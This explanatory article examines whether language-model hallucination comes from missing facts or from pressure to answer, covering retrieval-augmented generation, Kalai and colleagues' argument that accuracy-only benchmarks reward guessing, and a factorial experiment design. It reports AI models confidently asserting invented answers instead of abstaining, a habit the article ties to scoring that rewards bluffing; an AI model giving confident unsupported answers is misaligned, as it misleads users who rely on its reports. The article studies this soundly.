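# Does hallucination come from missing grounding? Comparing language models with and without retrieval

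## What are the two explanations of hallucination, and why compare models with and without retrieval?

A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next word from vast collections of text. They store what they retain of that text in their weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. They can produce a birthday or a court citation in the same confident tone whether or not the training text contained it.

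Two explanations of hallucination recur in the literature. One is that the model lacks the facts, so it produces a plausible false answer when nothing in its weights or the text it is given supports a true one. The other is that training and instructions push the model to answer whether or not it has the facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer, et al., 2025) lists gaps in the training data and grading that rewards fabrication as separate sources of hallucination, alongside limits from computability theory and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. Giving the model documents can supply missing facts, but countering the push to answer requires developers to change what they reward, because documents help only when they happen to contain the answer.

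Researchers have no settled name for the push for models to answer. They write of guessing incentives, an answer-or-decline policy and completion pressure, and "output policy pressure" is not an established term. The plainer phrase "pressure to answer" covers anything in training, scoring, instructions or conversation that makes a model more likely to answer.

### One question in two set-ups

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three models, without web search, for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three models got both the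 title and the year wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001.

In closed-book generation, a model answers from its trained weights alone, with no documents or search. Its parametric knowledge is what it can recall this way. The term "closed-book" goes back to Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who compared the task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* to an exam for which students must memorise everything beforehand. They took T5, a Google model that had learned to fill in blanks in web text, and trained it further on questions paired with answers, leaving out the reference articles that came with the questions.

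Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents relevant to the question to the model's input before it answers. A retriever searches a collection and ranks its passages by relevance. The system adds the top few to the question as context, and a generator (the language model itself) receives both and writes an answer. For the dissertation question, a good retriever would return a library record or personal page containing the title, and the generator would only need to copy it.

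Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and its first full design. They cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage z into a vector d(z), and another turned the question x into a vector q(x). The retriever gave each passage a probability p(z|x) proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)), so that passages whose vectors point the same way as the question's came out on top, and kept the top few. The generator, a model called BART with 400 million parameters, then read the question together with each passage in turn. In the simpler of two versions, the probability of an answer y was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

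p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

An answer therefore gets a high probability if the passages with high retrieval scores make it likely. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the question-reading half of the retriever together. Many current systems instead paste the retrieved text into the prompt of an already trained model without changing its weights, which is cruder but more useful for an experiment.

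An answer is grounded when information available to the model supports it. In RAG, that information is the retrieved text. A model without such support can still abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying that the information is missing. Its answering policy is its tendency to answer or abstain at a given level of support. None of the three models abstained when asked about the dissertation.

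### False answers and unsupported answers

"Hallucination" refers to two different faults. A factual hallucination is a false answer that the model asserts. A grounding violation is an answer that the supplied documents do not support, whether or not it is true. Suppose the retriever returns a list of Kalai's journal articles that doesn't mention the dissertation, and the model gives the correct title from its weights. The answer is true but ungrounded, so a count of false answers would miss the violation. If instead the retrieved page misprints the year and the model copies the misprint, the answer is grounded but false, and a count of unsupported answers would miss the error.

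True but unsupported answers are common enough to measure. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the system still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly, while a system that can only copy text from the passages would score zero. As they note, some of those answers may have rested on clues in the passages, so 11.8% is an upper estimate of what came from the weights alone.

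An older vocabulary, from work on summarisation, classifies hallucinations differently. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, calls an output intrinsically hallucinated if it contradicts its source, and extrinsically hallucinated if it adds something that neither the source nor any other accessible knowledge supports. A summary that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the article puts it in Paris is intrinsically hallucinated. How much an addition matters depends on the task, since a translation should add nothing, while a true addition is welcome in open conversation.

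Establishing that an answer is false also takes some care. Roberts and colleagues inspected 150 of T5's answers that a string-matching grader had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were plainly wrong. Twenty differed from the reference answer only in phrasing, and twenty were correct answers missing from the reference list. Another 17 were answers to questions with no fixed answer, such as who is secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The model answered James Brokenshire, but the reference answer was his successor, Karen Bradley. Any measured rate of factual hallucination includes some grading errors like these.

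### The case for missing grounding

The missing-facts explanation is strongest for facts that are rare, recent or private. A model can learn little from a single mention in an obituary. It cannot have learned a fact that postdates its training text, or the contents of a company's internal files unless someone put them into the training data. In all these cases the model has nothing to recall, so neither caution nor better reasoning would give it the right answer. Supplying the fact should remove the error.

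The founding papers studied two ways to supply a model with facts, storing them in its weights and retrieving them from an external store. Roberts and colleagues found that larger models store more. T5's score on the quiz questions of TriviaQA rose from 29.1 with 220 million parameters to 50.1 with 11 billion. But they warned that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Lewis and colleagues combined an external store with a much smaller generator and scored 44.5 on Natural Questions, against 36.6 for the best 11-billion-parameter T5. They also had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by BART alone and one by BART with retrieval. The judges found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART alone more factual in 7.1%. Because the store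 is separate from the model's weights, its owners can also replace it with a newer one when facts change.

These results support using retrieval more clearly than they support either explanation of hallucination. T5 and BART differ in size and training, so the gap in their Natural Questions scores combines the effect of the documents with the effects of all the other differences between the systems. The quiz-clue comparison isolates retrieval better because both versions use BART, though each was trained separately for the task. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) still makes the practical argument for retrieval, introducing RAG as a way to help with factual questions beyond the training data that requires additional storage and computation.

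A model may also hold a fact in its weights without being able to use it. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) tested BART and similar models and found that they had difficulty both remembering details and answering questions about the details they had remembered. Retrieval might therefore help a model that already holds the fact, by putting it where the model can use it.

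However, ignorance only explains why a chatbot doesn't give the right answer, not why it gives a wrong one. A person who has never heard of Kalai's dissertation will usually say so, and the three chatbots could have done the same.

### The case for pressure to answer

Kalai and colleagues give the fullest argument for why language models don't say "I don't know". Their paper opens by asking for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, and three different answers are unlikely to come from one mistaken memory. However, the prompt gave a format for the date and none for admitting ignorance, which may have encouraged the model to guess. The paper's explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

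The first half concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that this text contains no errors, and prove that a model fitted to it will produce some nonetheless. Their device is a yes-or-no test: is this output valid? Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. The language model itself serves as the judge, and passes a statement as valid if it assigns the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem ties the rate at which the model generates errors, err, to the rate at which it misjudges the test items, err_iiv (for "is it valid"):

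err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of misjudgement. In the first, the judge wrongly passes an error. Each such error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. In the second, the judge wrongly rejects a valid statement, which lies below the threshold. If the model is well calibrated, it gives the statements below the threshold, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. At most |V| of these statements are valid, and each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the total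 and the rest must fall on errors.

The hallucination rate then depends on how well a model can learn to tell valid responses from errors. Spelling follows patterns, and models rarely misspell, but birthdays follow no pattern. For any one person there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term |V|/|E| is about half a percent and barely lowers the bound. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper derives a further bound: after pretraining, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", which uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next draw will be something unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.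 The full theorem subtracts δ and two small corrections, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a hundred million examples, the corrections come to about two percentage points.

This half of the argument starts from missing knowledge, as the rival explanation does, but it also explains why the model asserts an answer anyway. The bound holds however often people say "I don't know" in the training text, because a model that imitates the text must give dates about as often as the text does. A model that always declined would make no errors, but it would imitate the text badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore deny that hallucination is inevitable. A question-answer database with a calculator attached, which declined everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated, but later stages of training can move a model in that direction. The bound also applies if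 hallucination is defined as text without grounding in the training data, since a falsehood cannot be grounded in data that contain no falsehoods.

Some errors fit neither explanation. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models went as high as 7, even though the evidence was in the question. The paper attributes these errors to a poor model, since language models read text in chunks of several letters. It notes that the reasoning model R1, which spells the word out, counts reliably.

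In the second half of the paper, Kalai and colleagues ask why hallucination survives post-training, the stage in which developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers could teach the model to decline when unsure, but they choose models and training methods largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine grade this way, and the tenth, WildBench, may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They compare the models to students who bluff in exams because a blank earns nothing.

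Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right, for a total of 64 correct answers and 36 false ones. Under right-or-wrong grading, the second model scores higher, 64 to 60.

How often a model ought to guess follows from the scoring rule. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong answer −k and an abstention 0, and let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. Answering has an expected score of

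p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−k) = p − k(1 − p).

It pays to answer when this is at least zero. Rearranging p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0 gives p(1 + k) ≥ k, and so

p ≥ k/(k + 1).

Most benchmarks set k = 0, which makes the threshold zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, then has a better expected score than abstaining. With k = 4, the threshold is 4/5. A model that is 70% likely to be right should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5. At 90%, the expected score rises to 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the model should answer. With this penalty, the guesser in the example above falls to 64 − 4 × 36 = −80, while the cautious model still scores 60.

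Kalai and colleagues instead start from a confidence target t. They propose that each question state this target and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes, so a target of 75% means a penalty of 3. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the later version corrects.) These calculations assume that the model has a usable estimate of p. There is evidence that pretrained models do. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

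In the published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added tests of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 for errors, however, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero.

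The same figures can be used to calculate how often each model answers instead of abstaining. The error rate is accuracy minus the score under a penalty of 1, and the attempt rate is accuracy plus the error rate. Without the safeguard, and with no rule stated, the attempt rate was about 99% for Gemini 3 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 93% for GPT-5 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had the lowest accuracy of the four, at 37%, but its error rate was about 30%, compared with 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4. A table of accuracy alone would rank Claude last and omit this difference in errors. The experiment used default settings and did not try to equalise cost, so it is better evidence about the scoring than about the models.

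The experiment does not show whether such scoring made the models guess in the first place. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the 2025 paper he co-authored as "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations and claims only that most evaluations encourage guessing. The link from benchmark to behaviour runs through many decisions about data, rewards and model selection, so establishing it takes experiments on training itself.

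### What retrieval changes

The two explanations are compatible, and writers often combine them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, defines confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, then traces it to training that rewards fluent answers over abstention. The two are very hard to separate in ordinary closed-book use. Roberts and colleagues' T5, for example, lacked many of the facts, but its training also taught it to output an answer, and exact-match scoring gave it no credit for declining. Either explanation would predict its false answers.

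Comparing models with and without retrieval can help separate the two explanations because retrieval ideally changes only the information available to the model. The weights, instructions and question stay the same, as do any guessing habits from training. In terms of the scoring rule, retrieval changes p, the chance of being right, while pressure to answer changes the threshold that p has to reach.

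A fall in errors alone therefore doesn't show that retrieval has made a model less reckless, because it may only have supplied missing facts. If the retrieved page contains the title of Kalai's dissertation, p is close to 1, and a reckless model and a cautious one will both answer correctly. The difference appears when the page doesn't contain the title. Then p hardly changes, and the cautious model abstains while the reckless one names a dissertation. Missing facts cannot explain an error that persists when the title is on the page.

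Ideally, adding retrieval would change nothing else, but the added documents lengthen the input and change how often models abstain, even when the documents do not contain the answer. Some newer designs are further from this ideal. *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025) describes systems that decide when to search, and others that use a draft answer to guide the next search. In such systems, the model's uncertainty can help determine what evidence it gets, so the causes are easier to separate when the experimenter chooses the documents.

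## How can the comparison tell the two causes apart?

Counting false answers with and without retrieved documents is not enough to tell the two causes apart, because a habit of guessing does no harm when the documents contain the answer. If retrieval reduces false answers from 60 to 5, we know that the documents helped, but not why the model gave 60 false answers without them instead of declining to answer.

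### Attempts and errors

For a false answer to occur, the model has to attempt the question and the attempt has to fail, so

wrong-answer rate = attempt rate × error rate among attempts.

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the same identity and warns that a method with a lower wrong-answer rate may only be answering fewer questions. A model that attempts 90 out of 100 questions and gets a third of them wrong gives 30 false answers, and so does a model that attempts 40 and gets three quarters of them wrong. The second model is more cautious and much less accurate, but counting false answers would not distinguish the two.

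A model that lacks facts mainly gets more of its attempted answers wrong, while a model under pressure to answer mainly attempts more questions. Dividing a model's wrong-answer rate by its attempt rate gives the share of its attempts that were wrong. In the SimpleQA tests by Kalai and colleagues, that share was about 49% for Grok 4 and about 45% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because these shares are similar, Grok 4's higher wrong-answer rate comes mostly from answering more often.

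Information and the pressure to answer still affect each other. A cautious model attempts more questions when a document contains the answer. A model that is allowed to decline tends to drop its weakest attempts first, which lowers the error rate among the rest. An experiment therefore has to vary the two factors separately and record both each time.

### Three kinds of evidence and two levels of pressure

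The fuller experiment has three evidence conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model gets only the question. In the second, it also gets answer-free context, which is text on the same topic and of matched length that does not contain the answer. In the third, it gets sufficient context, which contains enough information for a definite answer. The experimenter puts the text directly into the prompt instead of relying on a retriever. Huang points out that supplying a verified passage this way separates a failure to find evidence from a failure to use it.

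The experimenter crosses these conditions with at least two levels of pressure to answer. One prompt invites the model to abstain, for example with "If you do not know the answer, say so". The other demands an answer with "Always give your best answer, even if you are unsure". Every question goes through all six combinations, or cells, in what statisticians call a factorial design.

The two explanations give the clearest predictions in their strictest forms. On the strict missing-facts view, errors depend only on the information available, so allowing the model to decline should make little difference. On the strict pressure view, a model that lacks the facts would abstain if nothing pushed it to answer.

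| Evidence | Answer demanded | Abstention invited |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Both views: many false answers | Missing facts: many false answers. Pressure: few false answers, many abstentions |
| Answer-free context | Both views: many false answers | Missing facts: many false answers. Pressure: few false answers, many abstentions |
| Sufficient context | Both views: few false answers | Both views: few false answers |

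The predictions of the two views differ in only two cells of the table, where the model lacks the information and may decline to answer. A plain comparison of closed-book answers with RAG answers covers only one column. If the prompt in that column requires an answer, the predictions are the same in every cell.

If the model attempts every question when the prompt demands an answer, the attempt rate is 1 and the wrong-answer rate equals the error rate among attempts. The column for that prompt therefore measures how much information the model lacks. The other column shows how the model handles missing information when it may decline to answer. Any errors that remain when the model has sufficient context and is invited to abstain need another explanation, such as misreading or faulty grading.

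Real models are unlikely to match either strict view. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. It crossed four evidence conditions with different ways of stating a wrong answer, but did not vary whether the model was allowed to decline to answer.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. A model answers 100 questions in four of the six cells:

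| Evidence | Answer demanded | Abstention invited |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 100 attempts, 68 wrong | 50 attempts, 25 wrong |
| Sufficient context | 100 attempts, 6 wrong | 97 attempts, 4 wrong |

The model makes the most errors, 68, when it works closed-book and is told to answer. Supplying the answer reduces errors by 62, to 6. Inviting the model to abstain, without supplying anything, reduces them by 43, to 25. Together the two reductions total 105, which is more than the original 68 errors.

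The 62 and the 43 overlap because most of these errors need both causes. A model that invents a dissertation title lacks the real title and answers anyway. Either giving it the title or getting it to decline to answer would prevent the error, so the error counts towards both figures.

The size of the overlap follows from the fourth cell. Making both changes removes 68 − 4 = 64 errors. Suppose that neither change creates new errors, and that each of the 64 would yield to at least one of the changes on its own. The number that would yield to either is then 62 + 43 − 64 = 41. The 68 errors divide as follows:

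- 41 disappear with either change.
- 21 disappear only if the model gets the answer.
- 2 disappear only if the model has permission to decline.
- 4 survive both changes.

If one or two errors disappear only when the experimenter makes both changes together, the overlap is slightly larger, at 42 or 43.

Some of the 21 errors could come from falsehoods the model learned in training. A model that has learned a wrong date may give it with high confidence even when allowed to decline, but a document can still correct the error. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that sorts hallucinations by cause, puts such falsehoods in a different category from missing knowledge. Other errors may come from pressure to guess that the prompt did not remove. Permission to decline changes only the instructions, so a habit of guessing learned in training may persist.

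The two reductions can't be read as each cause's share of the errors, because they add up to 154% (62 out of 68 is 91%, and 43 out of 68 is 63%). Dividing the errors between the causes requires an arbitrary choice of which change to make first. If the experimenter supplies the answers first, they remove 62 errors and permission to decline removes another 2. In the opposite order, permission removes 43 and the answers remove another 21. Averaging the two orders gives 41.5 for the answers and 22.5 for permission, but no actual change would remove either number of errors.

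The experiment can show which intervention would remove an error, but the answer depends on the starting point. A developer who has no documents to supply could remove 43 errors by inviting the model to abstain, while one whose system already supplies the right page would remove only 2.

Supplying the answer raises the number of correct answers from 32 to 94, while inviting abstention lowers it to 25. If the model's other answers stay the same, the 50 questions it declines consist of 43 it would have got wrong and 7 it would have got right. Declining 50 questions at random would have removed only about 34 errors, so this model is better than chance at identifying its weak answers.

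### Keeping the answer out of the weights

The experiment also needs questions that the model cannot answer from parametric knowledge. If the model remembers the answer, it may respond correctly even when the documents omit it, and its response would then be little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't know.

The easiest remedy is closed-book screening, in which the experimenter first asks each question without documents and keeps those the model gets wrong. But one wrong answer is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that recur whatever the wording. It counts knowledge as accessible if any tested condition produces the right answer. A careful screen would therefore use several wordings and sample several answers to each.

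Screening also biases the sample. The model answered every selected question wrongly without retrieval, and some of those answers would improve if it were asked again, even without retrieval. So the experimenter needs to collect new closed-book answers for the measurement itself. A screen that keeps only wrong answers, like the one Pagadala and colleagues used, also discards the questions on which the model abstained, which makes the model look more likely to guess than it is.

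The alternative is to ask about facts that the model cannot have learned. Wu and colleagues used private data, fictional entities, and news reports and paper abstracts published between March and November 2025. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) built 3,000 questions about fabricated entities, events after the training cutoff, obscure facts, and values that they withheld from a supplied document. They treat the obscure facts as hard for a model to recall, but not necessarily unknown to it.

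Private and recent facts suit the six-cell design best, because a real document contains the answer and the experimenter can supply or withhold it. A question about a fabricated entity has no answer until someone writes a document that supplies one. For recent facts, the experimenter must check each model's training cutoff, since an event after one model's cutoff may fall before another's. The news items Wu and colleagues used postdate the training of most of the models they tested, but not necessarily all.

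A model may guess a fact correctly even when that fact is certainly absent from its weights. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions from wiki pages about the video game *Minecraft* that were created after 31 March 2025. They asked models these questions without retrieval to see whether any had already learned the answers. GPT-OSS 120B, whose published training cutoff is June 2024, scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data could not have included the pages, so Thakur and colleagues attribute its correct answers to guesses based on the game's older rules. Experimenters should measure this guessing rate instead of assuming it is zero.

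Removing the answer only from the documents does not separate the two causes, because the model may still remember it. For example, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses knowledge-gap questions, whose answers are missing from the document collection. These questions test grounding more directly than ignorance.

### What has to stay equal

The six cells should differ only in evidence and pressure. Any other difference between them can raise or lower the number of false answers, and the experimenter would then mistakenly attribute the effect to the documents or the prompt.

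The comparison has to use the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved version of the weights, with and without retrieval. A company may update a model without changing its name, and its chatbot with search may run on a different model from its service without search. Before their test, Do Rosario and colleagues fixed the model version behind each product. For one product whose settings could change, they checked the version again before every run and stopped if it did not match.

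The reasoning setting matters just as much. Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning, or "thinking", before they answer. Thakur and colleagues ran 13 models with thinking on and off, using the same weights. On questions about new *Minecraft* content, without retrieval, thinking lowered the rate at which models admitted they lacked the answer by 14 percentage points on average. With retrieved passages, the average change was below one point, because the rate rose by 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount in the other seven. If thinking is on when a model answers closed-book and off when it uses documents, part of the apparent effect of retrieval may be the effect of thinking. Şenol and colleagues avoided this problem by rejecting every response that used reasoning.

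Decoding settings control how randomly a model picks its next word and how long its output can be. A higher randomness setting in one cell can change both the answers and their consistency. A length limit can cut off a response before the answer appears, and a careless grader may count the result as an abstention or an error. *MuninAI* (2026), which tested a research assistant with and without retrieval, reports an accuracy of only 0.101 for gpt-oss-20b with retrieved text, which was caused by missing output rather than false content.

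Each cell must contain the same questions in the same words. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. The models' hallucination rate was 33.4% when asked what such a concept meant and 16.2% when asked whether it existed. A question about meaning presupposes that there is something to explain, so a small rewording can itself add pressure to answer.

Permission to decline needs even closer control, because models can be very sensitive to it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-4o-mini abstained on none of 100 questions by default and on all 100 when the prompt told it to abstain if it lacked evidence. The test supplied no context and credited only abstention, so it could not measure how many correct answers the instruction suppressed. But if an experimenter used the default prompt without documents and the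 stricter prompt with them, the change in wording could outweigh any effect of the documents.

Such a mismatch can happen by accident. After comparing three commercial RAG products, Do Rosario and colleagues discovered that their instruction to decline had reached only two of them. The third, made by their own employer, CustomGPT.ai, did not accept the instruction in the same form. It still abstained most often, so the error probably did not improve its results, but the three products' abstention rates are not strictly comparable.

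The wording must also make sense with and without documents. "If you do not know the answer, say so" works in all six cells, but "Answer only from the text" makes no sense when there is no text, and it also forbids the model to use what it remembers. Thakur and colleagues found that a prompt restricting models to the supplied context made them decline many questions they could have answered.

A prompt that encourages abstention too strongly can leave too few answers to study. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether a model would pick an outdated statement over a newer one. An early prompt encouraged the reply UNKNOWN, and the model gave it to 34 of 74 questions in one condition and 38 in another. These abstentions obscured the error under study, so the researchers switched to a prompt that did not encourage them. The six-cell design needs both kinds of prompt because it treats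 abstention as part of the result.

The length of the input can also change the answers, even when the extra text is irrelevant. In the same early experiment, the model answered 53 of 100 questions correctly when it saw only the latest relevant statement, and 65 when three unrelated statements were added. If the added statements had been useful, an experimenter might have credited the whole gain to their content. Pagadala and colleagues therefore kept their neutral text within 10% of the length of the text containing the answer. More text can also make a model less likely to abstain. When Thakur and colleagues doubled the number of retrieved passages from five to ten, the average rate of correct abstention in 11 models fell from 56.8% to 51.7%.

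Thakur and colleagues raised the tool budget, the number of searches and other actions a system allows, by letting models request up to two more rounds of retrieval when they judged the first passages inadequate. Across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra rounds changed the search queries, the amount of text and the number of times the model assessed its evidence, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the drop in abstention. The simplest solution for the six-cell design is to turn search off and supply the text.

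Scoring needs at least three labels: correct, wrong and abstained. Nobody can calculate the attempt rate from "correct" and "not correct" alone. In trial runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that the program they used to detect abstentions was failing without any warning. Their fallback would have marked every abstention as a wrong answer, so the product that abstained most would have appeared to give the most wrong answers. Technical failures need a fourth label, because an empty response is neither an attempt nor an abstention.

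Some replies are hard to classify. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives in *Minecraft*, Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognised and would therefore give 0 points. The armour exists and gives 4 points, but it appeared on the wiki only after the supplied pages' cutoff date. The model rejected the question's premise but also made a claim it had no basis for. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it separately from abstention. When they counted premise denials as abstentions instead, their main findings on retrieval held, but those on thinking changed. Experimenters should therefore decide how to count premise denials before seeing the results.

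Graders should also work blind, without knowing which cell an answer came from. In one study, do Rosario and colleagues hid each product's identity from three grading models, which agreed unanimously on 98.9% of answers. Complete blinding is harder when the cells give the model different evidence, because a reply such as "The provided context does not contain the answer" reveals that the model had documents.

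Finally, each cell needs repeated samples, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. In the tests by Do Rosario and colleagues, roughly 1–3% of outcomes changed between repeats. That much variation hardly affects the gap between 68 and 25 errors in the worked example, but it could produce the gap between 6 and 4. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test of abstention, had each model answer every question three times with the correct option present and three times with it absent. Repeats can also show whether a model keeps giving one false belief or invents a new answer each time.

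### Documents as a cue to answer

Even with all these controls, comparing closed-book answers with RAG answers may change both causes at once. A page of relevant text adds information, but it may also add pressure to answer by suggesting to the model that the question has an answer and that it should give one.

Answer-free context gives the model a relevant document that doesn't contain the answer. The change from closed-book to answer-free context therefore shows the effect of having text to read, and the further change to sufficient context shows the effect of the answer itself.

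Suppose that, in the invented example, answer-free context with a demand for an answer produces 74 errors. The text alone has then raised errors from 68 to 74, and the answer has cut them from 74 to 6. The plain comparison shows only the net reduction of 62, which understates the effect of the missing fact. If answer-free context instead produced 50 errors, the text alone would have removed 18 and the answer only 44, but the plain comparison would still show a reduction of 62.

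The second pattern is a realistic possibility, since documents often prompt models to decline to answer. Thakur and colleagues found that correct abstention rose significantly in 38 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting when prompts included passages without the answer. *MuninAI* reports that a fixed set of retrieved abstracts raised the abstention rate from 0.226 to 0.749 for Qwen3.6 and from 0.040 to 0.498 for Qwen3.8. When the relevant abstract was missing, these models tended to conclude that the information was unavailable, though they could sometimes have answered from memory.

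The strength and direction of the cue also depend on the text. *CLADE* (2026) compares medical reference pages that have no information about the answer with pages that give only the broader family it belongs to. On questions about what a drug treats, Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly on 2.2% of questions paired with the first kind of page and 26.0% of questions paired with the second. Partial information seems to mislead the model more than missing information does, but part of the difference comes from the questions, because those paired with family-only pages also drew more wrong answers closed-book.

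Using each question as its own control removes that difference. The experimenter can take the sufficient context, delete the answer and anything that implies it, and fill the gap with neutral text of the same length. The question, topic and style then stay the same, and the main change is whether the context contains the answer.

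## How much hallucination disappears when retrieval is added?

On short factual questions, retrieval removes nearly all false answers if the documents contain the answer. In the best-matched recent test, one model's wrong-answer rate fell from about 55% to 2%. Retrieval helps less with long answers and questions that need interpretation. In one benchmark of long answers, it roughly halved the rate of hallucinated claims. Legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17–33% of questions.

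*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) reports that dialogue models made false statements regardless of their size or training data, and that retrieving text from Wikipedia significantly reduced the problem without making the models worse at conversation. Later studies have tested commercial products and general-purpose chatbots, and a few compared the same model with and without retrieval.

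### One model with and without documents

Do Rosario and colleagues ran the closest such comparison in August 2026. They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, and collected one web document for each. They loaded all the documents into each of three commercial RAG products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and put every question to each product three times. A baseline system answered the same questions without documents. OpenAI's product and the baseline both ran on gpt-5.4 with reasoning turned off, which makes them the best-matched pair.

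| gpt-5.4 | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% | 66.0% |
| With OpenAI's retrieval | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Without documents, the model attempted 84.0% of the questions and got 66.0% of those attempts wrong, so it answered 55.4% of all questions wrongly (0.840 × 0.660). With documents, it attempted 96.7% and got 2.0% of those attempts wrong, or 1.9% of all questions. Retrieval therefore removed about 97% of the false answers.

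That reduction came entirely from more accurate answers rather than greater caution, since the model attempted more questions with documents than without. If its accuracy on attempted questions had stayed the same, the higher attempt rate would have raised the wrong-answer rate to about 64%.

The result fits the missing-facts explanation, but it doesn't rule out pressure to answer, since both predict few errors once the model has the answer. The baseline is more informative. The RAG products' prompt included wording for declining, and the baseline received a version adapted for answering without documents. It still attempted 84% of the questions, although only about a third of its attempts were right. By the scoring threshold described earlier, answering at that success rate is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point (0.34/0.66 ≈ 0.52).

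The model gave about 554 false answers per 1,000 questions, even though the prompt allowed it to decline. On the strict pressure view, it should have given few. Either ignorance is enough to produce false answers, or the model has a habit of guessing that one line in a prompt doesn't remove. The experiment had no prompt that demanded an answer, so we can't tell how much permission to decline helped.

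Both systems used the same model, reasoning setting and output length limit, and the same panel of graders scored their answers. Their prompts differed because OpenAI's product was told to rely on its documents, and the retrieved text made its input longer. The test did not include an answer-free condition across the 1,000 questions.

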